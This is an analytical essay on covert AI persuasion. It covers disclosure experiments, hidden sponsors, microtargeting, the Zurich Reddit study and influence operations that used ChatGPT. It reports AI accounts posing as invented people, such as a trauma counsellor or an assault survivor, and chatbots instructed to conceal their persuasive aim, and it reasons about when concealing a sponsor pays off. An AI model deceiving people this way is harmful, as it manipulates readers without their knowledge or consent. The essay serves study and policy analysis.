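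The size of the disclosure's effect is surprising because participants in all three groups had read that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They could have worked out that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. Perhaps people don't keep this in mind unless something reminds them, or perhaps they reacted to learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the card revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together. A campaign whose chatbot had no such instructions might lose less influence by being open.

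A warning can work without any information about the particular chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two studies in which a total of 3,208 Americans talked with a model that usually argued against their existing view. One study was about housing policy and the other covered fifteen political questions. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that developers and users can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

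Pooling the two studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. The general warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points in the first study and 3.2 points in the second, though the second result fell just short of statistical significance on its own. In the second study, also telling some people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. The warning did not measurably reduce trust in generative AI. People read the warning immediately before they talked to the model, and it might have had much less effect if they had read it at school or on a poster a month earlier.

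Warnings do not work against every kind of influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people described a real conflict in their lives to a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no banner, but were about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship. A banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect.

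One possible reason is that a chatbot that takes your side gives you nothing to argue against. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their disclosure worked less well on people who already supported the policy, so agreement can't be the whole explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood, and the banner didn't change how understood they felt. If so, warnings would be less effective against a companion of the kind Barnes described, which influences users through friendship, than against a chatbot that argues for a policy.

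### Knowing whom it serves

Experiments have tested this less directly. In the closest study, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) examined what happens when people think an AI favours their political opponents. Each of 2,144 Americans had a three-round conversation in which ChatGPT argued against an economic belief that they held but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves.

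Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. Another read that the model's training data leaned towards sources favouring the party they opposed. A third read a stronger version, which included a picture of Sam Altman with a politician from that party. Democrats saw him with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi. A fourth group read about bias in no particular direction.

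Agreement with the mistaken belief, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the milder warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning removed 28% of the effect. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% completely reversed their view without a warning and 22.1% did so after the stronger one. Both warnings also significantly reduced persuasion compared with the message about bias in no particular direction. People who read the stronger warning stayed interested in the conversation, writing more and arguing more.

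The group with the blank screen provides the neutral baseline that Hovland and Weiss lacked. Compared with that group, apparent loyalty to the other party reduced the chatbot's effect by 0.22 SD. Kumkale and colleagues' 0.35 SD was the gap between a trusted source and a distrusted one, so it makes sense that the gap between a distrusted source and an unlabelled one is smaller. A bad reputation does reduce persuasion, but the chatbot here kept almost three quarters of its effect.

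A leading actor might lose more persuasive power than this. ChatGPT had a strong case because it was defending the consensus among economists and had been instructed to remain truthful. A company arguing for a weak claim would have less convincing arguments to offer once people doubted its motives. The warnings were also about a general lean in ChatGPT, not about someone using it to get something from the conversation. An AI company's chatbot arguing against AI regulation would have a much more obvious conflict of interest, and none of these experiments tested a case like that.

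Commercial sponsorship seems to bother people less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people used a chatbot to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the books were sponsored. When the chatbot promoted those books without disclosing the sponsorship, 61.2% of participants chose one. When participants received a warning and saw "Sponsored" beside each promoted book, 55.5% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. These participants knew that the chatbot was promoting the book but not on whose behalf. Choosing a bad free book also does little harm, and shoppers are used to seeing sponsored products.

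Some people will notice a slant without any label, but it may still influence them. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that people in one study who recognised a chatbot's bias were influenced as much as those who did not.

### What a sponsor would gain by hiding each fact

A sponsor with a good argument would gain little from pretending that its chatbot is human. The pretense might even make the chatbot less persuasive, since some people are more open to an AI than to a human opponent. Posing as a person helps more when the message depends on coming from real people, as with a nurse's story or a crowd of supporters, and perhaps when the subject is the listener's own health.

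Hiding the intent to persuade makes a bigger difference. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, it doubled the effect from 6.3 points to 12.6. Their chatbot hid its aim only by not mentioning it, and still made the full case for the policy. Disguising the arguments themselves makes them less persuasive. When Salvi and colleagues told their shopping chatbot to promote books so subtly that nobody would notice, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, compared with 55.5% when the sponsorship was labelled. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found a larger gap in politics, where eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted views by 0.034 SD and one openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD.

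The gain from hiding a sponsor depends on how much people dislike the sponsor. If the 28% reduction in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study is a fair guide, a distrusted sponsor that speaks openly would keep 72% of the effect it could have had anonymously. If exposure before a vote would remove the effect entirely, hiding has a larger expected effect only when the chance of staying hidden is above 72%. In the earlier example of keeping a campaign secret for a year, a sponsor with two insiders would have a chance just above 72%, while one with ten would have a much lower chance and do better to speak openly. If being open about its intent would halve a sponsor's effect, the break-even chance is 50%.

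Exposure might not undo all of the persuasion, which would make hiding the source more attractive. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for a dollar, and later told them which books the chatbot had been promoting. The share who preferred to keep their book then fell by only about five percentage points. But exposure can also bring punishment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants supported stronger penalties against the campaign when they knew what its chatbot was trying to do.

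The calculation also assumes that people would listen to an open sponsor. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, and only five of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card quit while it was on the screen. Outside a study, someone who sees that a chatbot wants to change their opinion can close the window. Hiding the intent or the sponsor may therefore help more with getting people to start a conversation than with persuading them during it.

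### What the law requires senders to disclose

Most disclosure rules for chatbots cover whether the speaker is a machine, but other facts about the source matter more when the chatbot is making an argument.

| Rule | Applies to | Machine | Intent | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Chatbots and other AI that interacts directly with people | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |
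| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Political advertising | No | In part | Yes |
| California's bot law | Bots that mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote | Yes | No | No |
| California's companion chatbot law | Chatbots that people use for company | Yes, if a user could mistake it for a person | No | No |

Article 50 became applicable on 2 August 2026. Its rule on published text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper can print an AI-written article without a label if an editor reviews it and takes responsibility. California's bot law, in force since 2019, covers only accounts that run almost entirely automatically, so it does not cover a person who posts an AI's arguments as their own. It also covers only attempts to influence purchases and elections, so it probably does not cover a bot that tries to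 turn people against a bill between elections.

The EU's political advertising rules come closer to what the experiments suggest would help. Political adverts must be labelled as political and name their sponsor, and people who see a targeted advert must be able to find out why it was aimed at them. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that these rules do not cover chatbots. They argue for applying the same reasoning to persuasive AI, so that users know they are talking to an AI and what its purpose is.

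Such a law would depend on sponsors reporting their aims truthfully, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare a company's disclosure with its chatbot's instructions, but would first have to know which company to investigate. Orchinik and Rand's general warning avoids this problem because a school, a platform or a rival company can give it without knowing who the sponsor is.

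## Personalised messages from an undisclosed sender

A sponsor can stay hidden by writing to people one at a time under another name. Suppose a technology company wants to defeat a bill that would limit new data centres. Its AI uses an account with an ordinary name to message an electrician, asking what the bill will do to construction work in the county. It also messages a retired teacher about the property tax that pays for the local school. Both can reply and get an answer within a minute, without being able to tell that the messages come from the company's AI.

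This goes further than ordinary *microtargeting*, which means choosing or writing a message to fit what the sender knows about its recipient. A campaign might pay a platform to show an advert about pensions to people over 60 and one about rents to people under 30. The recipients can usually see that these are adverts and who paid for them. The electrician and the teacher also get messages tailored to them, but the sponsor is hidden and, unlike with an advert, they can reply and get an answer.

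Fears about personalised political messages predate chatbots. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target adverts in the 2016 American election, and its chief executive said it could sway people by playing on their psychological weaknesses. The firm closed in 2018 after investigations in several countries. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) judge that the firm probably exaggerated its claims.

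### From personal data to a conversation

The sender starts by working out what the recipient is like from what they unintentionally reveal online. Simchon and colleagues cite a review of 327 studies, which concluded that personal data reliably reveal many characteristics, including sexual orientation. They also cite a study in which a computer given 300 of a person's Facebook likes assessed their personality more accurately than their spouse did.

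Next, the sender chooses or writes a message to match the recipient. This step used to limit campaigns because somebody had to write and check every version. A language model can produce a new version for each recipient from a short instruction.

The sender can then deliver the message as a text, a private message or a reply to something the recipient posted. If the recipient answers, the AI can respond to their objections and keep a record for next time. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that American campaigns already use what voters tell their chatbots to shape later messages.

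### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested much of this on people who had not agreed to take part. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Someone posts an opinion there, and others try to talk them out of it. If a comment makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta".

The researchers ran accounts that posed as ordinary users. According to their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they randomly assigned each new post to one of three kinds of reply:

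- **Generic**: the models saw only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalised**: the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-style**: the reply came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had won deltas in the past.

For each post, the software drafted sixteen replies, and another model chose one by comparing them in pairs. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but people later deleted more than half of them, which left 478 to analyse.

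| Who wrote the comment | Comments that won a delta | Plausible range (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community-style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The human figure covers only direct replies to the poster, since people also comment to agree or chat. The average user may not try very hard, so the researchers also compared the AI with individual people. The personalised version did better than 98% of "experts", regular users who had earned at least 30 deltas. The result held up when the researchers took response times into account, so the AI did not win just by replying quickly.

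Personalisation itself made little difference. If the 478 posts were split evenly among the three versions, each version had about 160, and replies personalised using a hundred of the poster's old comments earned roughly 29 deltas, compared with 27 for generic replies. A difference that small could easily be chance. Replies from a model trained on the forum's winning comments did worse than either, perhaps because the model learned how successful commenters sound but not why they succeed.

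#### Invented identities

Some of the accounts claimed experiences that no AI has had. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These characters work like the forged letter from a bishop, but the forger has an advantage because no real person exists who could deny writing the messages.

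Reddit let the forum's moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?*. In 42.9%, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or being a survivor of something. About 65% appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources such as laws or research, while only 3.9% claimed formal credentials. Earlier research on the forum suggests that people there mostly make no such claims to authority. The AI seems to have presented itself as someone with first-hand experience more often than as an expert.

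Two of the study's other figures are less worrying than they look. Jaidka and Ahmed report "identity targeting" in 46.1% of comments, but their examples include a comment that mentions American tourists in a discussion about America and Europe. That comment refers to the topic and isn't evidence that the AI used a profile of the reader. They also find that 93.3% of comments disagreed with the poster, far more than is usual among human commenters. The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the poster's view, so the high rate may mostly reflect where the accounts were commenting.

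The released archive doesn't record which version wrote each comment, and the analysis doesn't compare comments that won deltas with comments that didn't, so the analysis can't show whether the false identities helped. They probably helped in discussions that depended on personal experience.

#### The reaction

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and made formal legal demands of the researchers. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the lead researcher later received a formal warning. The Decoder reports that the team decided not to publish its results.

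The researchers say no user ever raised the concern that AI had written the accounts' comments. Some may have suspected it and kept quiet, but the secret lasted four months and came out only because the researchers revealed it. This is decent evidence that a few dozen such accounts can go unnoticed on a busy forum.

#### What the experiment cannot show

People go to r/changemyview to have their opinions challenged, and its members treat changing your mind as something to be proud of. A stranger who sent the same arguments to someone who hadn't asked for them would surely do worse than 18%. The comparison with human commenters is more informative, because they were writing for the same audience.

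A delta can also mark a small change of opinion. In an example from the researchers, a poster wants schools to pay more to teachers of subjects that are hard to staff. A commenter objects that this would breed resentment between colleagues, and the poster awards a delta because the objection raised factors they had ignored. The poster may still want the higher pay. Nobody asked posters for their opinions again a month later, as was done in the survey experiments.

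The deleted posts could also make the reported rate quite different from the true one, if people who had just lost an argument were more or less likely than others to delete their post.

The experiment also does not measure the effect of hiding the sponsor and the use of AI, because every account hid both, leaving no openly labelled accounts for comparison. The comments were public, so other users could reply to a bad argument, whereas someone who receives a private message has no such help. The released comments come from 1,515 discussions, so the accounts seldom wrote more than once in the same one. The experiment therefore tested single, well-aimed replies more than long conversations.

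### What personalisation adds

Studies of personalisation seem to contradict each other, and they personalised messages in different ways. Before chatbots were common, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues targeted political adverts by traits such as age, ideology and moral values, in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). Simchon and colleagues showed British participants real Facebook adverts, and then versions that GPT-3 and ChatGPT had rewritten to suit people who were more or less open to new experiences. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write a 200-word message for each participant on the spot, using up to nine facts the participant had given about themselves. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people debated for ten minutes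 with either a person or GPT-4. Half of these opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

| Study | Comparison for the fitted message | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Untargeted messages | Opinions on policies | An advantage that varied a lot by policy; extra traits added nothing |
| Simchon and colleagues | Adverts that suited the person's personality less well | How persuasive people rated the advert | A small advantage |
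| Hackenburg and Margetts | The best general message GPT-4 could write | Opinions on four issues | 4.83 points against 6.20, not a significant difference |
| *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* | A human opponent, or GPT-4 without the personal facts | Agreement with the opponent's side | Better than a human; not significantly better than GPT-4 without the facts |

The original paper reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive when it had the personal facts, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a mistake in that calculation. The facts raised the odds of a participant agreeing more with the AI by an estimated 48.7%, with a plausible range from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise. If the facts made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about seven times in a hundred. With 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, the study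 was too small to settle whether the facts made it more persuasive. People who received the same facts about their opponents got no measurable benefit.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each study compared. A message that fits someone well can persuade them more than one that fits them badly, yet no more than a good general message. Hackenburg and Margetts tested all three. On support for NATO, messages using correct facts about the recipient moved people by 5.62 points and messages using incorrect facts by 0.96, so fit appears to matter a great deal among personalised messages. The general message moved people by 8.37 points. Simchon and colleagues compared better-fitting adverts with worse-fitting ones, without an equivalent general message.

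Simchon and colleagues asked participants to rate how persuasive an advert seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, not whether it had changed their minds. They estimate that matching adverts to personality would "persuade" another 2,490 people out of 100,000, but this means that 2,490 more people would rate the advert above the middle of the scale. People who rate a message as persuasive do tend to move towards it, but the connection is far from exact. The effect was also weaker for the adverts that AI had rewritten than for the real ones, and with GPT-3 it was not statistically significant.

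Other early experiments also had mixed results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when they matched the reader's psychological profile. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports no clear gain from customised messages over a single generic one. Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into the GPT-4 result. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that better models or methods might use personal data more effectively.

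Personalisation may have brought no gain because the best argument for a policy is much the same for everyone. Hackenburg and Margetts also suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe, or treated all members of a group alike. A 70-year-old Republican who cares mostly about fishing rights may not like a message plainly written for "older conservatives". Messages based on nine facts about a person did no better than messages based on one. Participants were also 3 percentage points more likely to think an AI had written the message when it used their details, which a hidden sender would want to avoid.

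A real sponsor would also have to guess some of the facts that these participants supplied. Messages based on the wrong facts moved people by an average of 3.12 points across the four issues. If a quarter of a sponsor's profiles were wrong, its personalised messages would average about 4.4 points (0.75 × 4.83 + 0.25 × 3.12), compared with 6.20 for the general message, which needs no profile. These estimates are too uncertain to show that personalisation backfires, but they give a sponsor little reason to collect the data.

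*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggests that personalisation might matter more in conversation. The large British study of 2025 tested this and found a gain of only 0.4 points. This is probably because people in a conversation say what bothers them, and the AI can respond to that without knowing their age. The "generic" replies in Zurich had the same advantage, because each poster had just written out their reasons. If someone says they oppose a new railway because of the noise, that is likely to help the AI more than their last hundred comments would.

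Personal data could still help a sponsor decide whom to contact and about what. None of these experiments tested this, because the researchers chose the subject and the participants had agreed to read about it. The electrician might ignore a message about school taxes but open one about construction work, even if both would be equally persuasive once read.

### Getting people to reply

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used AI conversation on a large scale outside research. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that used chatbots to exchange texts with voters. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who is "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that the campaign was listening to them. The campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions for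 talking to voters, and it can then hold thousands of conversations a day. Some of the chatbots only answer questions and record what voters care about, while others try to change voters' minds.

A person usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, which few do. In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to Tadepalli, citing CBS News. At those rates, of every million people texted, 17,000 would reply and 1,700 to 3,400 would stay engaged for at least an hour. Some of the campaign's voters who stayed that long may have spent most of the hour doing other things, since people often take twenty minutes to answer a text.

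A campaign before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026 did no better. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), a group called Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Just over 10,000 of them, about 0.9%, replied. Taylor won easily, so the result doesn't show whether the chatbot helped.

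Vendors give higher numbers. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells AI texting to campaigns, told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But Santalucia also said that the company's 2.5 million texts in 2026 had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per hundred texts. The two claims are consistent if most people got several texts, or if many of the responses did not become conversations.

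With reply rates this low, even a very persuasive conversation would have almost no effect on average. If 1.7% of people replied and each moved by 10 points, about the average in the British study, the average effect across everyone the campaign texted would be 0.17 points. If only those who stayed for an hour moved, again by 10 points, it would be between 0.02 and 0.03 points. The people who reply may also be unusual, since some will already be supporters and others will write back only to complain.

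These chatbots were less covert than the Zurich accounts. The one in Wisconsin introduced itself as a virtual assistant, and California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose this in the first message. A hidden sponsor that posed as a neighbour might get more replies, or it might get fewer. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, Andrew Missey, a founder of the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, says some people are keener to talk when they know it is an AI. His claim is an impression rather than a measurement, and he has a commercial interest in it.

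Either way, a hidden sender would face much the same obstacles. Phones increasingly filter out texts from unknown numbers, and people have grown tired of political messages. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day, told Javaid that "you really can't tell who they're coming from". A sponsor gains little by hiding its name from someone who already ignores every text from a stranger.

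The Zurich researchers avoided this problem by going where people were asking for a reply, but such places are small. In four months they won about 70 deltas on the posts they could analyse, whereas the Wisconsin chatbot drew more than 10,000 replies in a single race. An AI that didn't wait for a researcher to check its comments could cover many more forums, but it would need more accounts, and moderators would have more comments in which to spot a pattern.

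## Messages passed on by people who are already trusted

People who ignore a text from a stranger may still listen to a friend, a local paper or a podcaster they have followed for years. The sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld studied this kind of influence in *Personal Influence* (1955). Their interviewers asked roughly 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, whose advice had affected their choices in shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. Katz and Lazarsfeld described a *two-step flow of communication*, in which ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow a subject closely, and then to people who follow it less. Many opinion leaders were relatives, friends or neighbours of the people they influenced.

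A sponsor could therefore reach many people by persuading a few trusted people. The experiments on source credibility suggest that a trusted messenger should also make the message more persuasive. But someone who follows a subject closely is probably harder to mislead about it, and may change the message before passing it on.

AI makes messages easier to write, but it does not provide trusted people to pass them on. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, said that operators would still struggle without a credible way to put their content in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI's later record fits this. It has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts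 Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Some of that difference may be due to skill, since operators who can get content past an editor are probably better at other parts of running an operation too.

A sponsor can pay trusted people, deceive them, use their names without asking, or help people who already agree with it to speak up.

### Paying influencers

Tenet Media was a Tennessee company that launched in November 2023 with a group of popular conservative commentators. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, over a scheme to secretly fund and direct an American media company. The charges did not name the company, but The Record notes that several reporters identified it as Tenet from details in them.

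According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*, RT sent the company about $9.7 million through foreign shell companies, nearly 90% of the money the U.S. company received. Notes on the payments often described them as purchases of electronics. These are allegations, and both employees were at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

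The commentators knew that somebody was paying them, but some apparently did not know who. Prosecutors say that the RT employees and Tenet's founders deceived two of them, who had more than 2.4 million and 1.3 million YouTube subscribers, according to CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions*. Fortune (2024) reports that the Justice Department did not accuse the influencers of wrongdoing. RT didn't need the commentators to trust it as long as they trusted the founders. One commentator, Matt Christiansen, wondered in a promotional video whether he had been duped, but said he trusted the founders.

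RT's money let Tenet launch quickly, about a month after the first payments arrived, but the commentators' audiences did not follow them there. Tenet's nearly 2,000 videos had about 16 million YouTube views, an average of about 8,000 each. RT paid roughly 60 cents per view, not counting views on other platforms. According to Anchorage Daily News (2024), the commentators all kept posting on their own channels, and Tenet's view counts were noticeably low.

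RT also had to work with people who had their own opinions. After a terrorist attack on a Moscow music venue, an RT employee asked a founder to blame Ukraine and the United States. But many of the videos were about subjects such as immigration and inflation, which the commentators would probably have covered anyway, so RT may have spent much of its money on opinions that viewers could already hear for free.

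A campaign that came to light in November 2026 is closer to the case of a distrusted AI company. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concludes that more than 80 influencers on X have likely taken money over more than a year to promote articles that mostly favour the AI industry. Some of the articles defend selling chips to China and others attack "AI doomers". A marketing company called Urban Legend appears to have organised the campaigns. Most of the posts do not mention a sponsor, but one labelled as an advert named Build American AI, a group with undisclosed donors and ties to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Model Republic inferred the payments, and Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, also treats them as an allegation.

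If the inference is right, the campaigns lasted surprisingly long. If each person had a 1% chance of talking in any month, as in the earlier example, the chance of 80 people all keeping quiet for a year would be less than one in ten thousand. Influencers may be less likely to talk than that, or they may know only the marketing company and have little to reveal about its client.

Sometimes a sponsor can use an influencer without paying. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage a real influencer's posts criticising the United States. The influencer need not know that the fans are fake, but the sponsor can only encourage what the influencer already says.

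### Deceiving editors

An editor can pass on a sponsor's message without knowing there is a sponsor. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* exposed an operation it called Bogus Bylines, in which people in Iran wrote under the names of seven invented Western journalists. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of their articles, most of them about the US-Iran war, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI thought the operators were probably a commercial firm working for a client, but could not identify them.

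The operators used ChatGPT to polish their articles, fit them to each outlet's guidelines and write emails to editors. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how a column by one invented journalist, "Ervin B. Hoskins", reached the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida, through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, thought the column was thoughtful and suited his readers, and he did not check who Hoskins was because he had come to trust PeaceVoice over those years.

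Editors gave the operators an audience as well as respectability. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The same operation's social media comments got few likes, views or replies. Follower counts exaggerate the articles' readership, though, because most followers never open a given article.

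Not every article had to get past an editor. One of the invented writers posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can publish without prior review. By contrast, Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The count of published articles leaves out any pitches that editors turned down.

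To be accepted, an article had to resemble what the outlet already ran. This limits what a sponsor can say, and many readers probably already agreed with the article. A column against the war may not change many minds in a publication that opposes the war. As Mina points out, the arguments didn't have to be false, and the identity of the person making them misled readers.

The tactic is older than chatbots. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) cites earlier campaigns in which invented journalists submitted articles to real publications. According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*, OpenAI compared the Iranian personas to "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist from a 2017 Russian campaign. AI mainly helped with the language. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled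 to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

The first known article appeared in July 2025, eight months before the war led the operators to publish much more. When they did, they already had bylines an editor could look up. Their cover was still weak, because Instagram's information on Hoskins's account placed it in Iran. After the exposure, Middle East Monitor took down the author pages and PeaceVoice tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. A rule about AI text would not stop someone from submitting a human-written article under a false name.

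### Borrowing names and institutions

The International Burke Institute listed experts as part of its community without trying to persuade them to support it. Its website described an "expert community" in Israel that included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. It also published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia and disparaged Western countries. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported that people very likely based in Russia had been using ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute.

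OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. At least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, appeared on the site, but none had heard of it, according to the council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. UNICEF denied being a partner. The institute disputed press coverage of the case in an unsigned statement that did not address UNICEF's denial.

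Borrowing a famous person's name needs no payment or consent, but that person can deny any involvement, and each added name means another person who might object. A borrowed name also brings no audience. Chomsky's name might reassure someone who looked the institute up, but he was not telling anyone to read it. Eighteen months after the website was registered, typical posts promoting the institute still got few views. The operators' Telegram channels did better, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

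OpenAI's other October case, a Russian operation it called Dark Clark, used both deceived people and borrowed authority. Its operators apparently used an invented person named Mia Clark to run a "Social Research Center" in Latin America, which said it studied the region's Indian diaspora. Antoniuk reports that the centre's employees seem to have worked in good faith and that much of what it published looked like their original research. Real researchers can interview experts and answer questions about their work, which gave the centre a depth that the Burke Institute's copied articles lacked.

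The operators of one hoax say they emailed schools in May 2026, posing as the education authority in Lima, Peru. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Polish civilians. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. After a Polish news outlet covered the event, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who said they supported Bandera.

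The operators had little control over the story once others took it up. It worked because it played on an old grievance between Poles and Ukrainians, and the politician may already have held a similar view of Bandera's supporters. Other Dark Clark forgeries spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

The sponsor can also be deceived. Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and OpenAI found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. A sponsor that hides behind several layers of people may struggle to find out whether its campaign is working.

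Those reports also helped OpenAI catch them. In all these OpenAI cases, the company could see what the operators were asking its model to write. If an AI company ran a campaign on its own model, no other company would see those requests. Outsiders would have to rely on other clues, such as an account's location, a suspicious payment or an expert finding their name on a strange website.

### Helping supporters to speak up

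A sponsor can have real people post its messages as their own instead of inventing or stealing identities. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call this *cyborg propaganda*. An organiser decides on a message, and AI turns it into a different post for each participant, in roughly that person's style. The participants then publish the posts on their personal accounts. Unlike invented citizens, they have friends and relatives who know them and may take their opinions seriously.

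Kunst and colleagues cite reporting on LogiVote, a commercial platform that writes a unique comment for each user to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Organised posting existed before this, and an app called Act.IL coordinated volunteers until 2022. But earlier campaigns often gave everyone similar text, which platforms could detect. AI can write different text for each person at almost no cost, and laws that distinguish bots from people don't fit real people who choose to post comments written by AI.

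There is a case for allowing this. Kunst and colleagues consider whether such tools might work a bit like a trade union, letting ordinary people combine their influence against elites who already have plenty. Someone who struggles to write may also welcome help saying what they believe. But readers are deceived if they think thousands of people each decided independently to speak, when an organiser prompted them all.

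Participants can refuse to post, change the wording or forget about the app. Thousands of participants are very unlikely to keep the app secret, although they may not know who is paying for it. The sponsor also needs supporters. Few people may volunteer to defend an unpopular technology company, but electricians who want the work might gladly post in favour of a new data centre. Software can write the posts in seconds, but finding and organising supporters could take months. Kunst and colleagues make a conceptual argument, so they don't estimate how many readers such posts would persuade.

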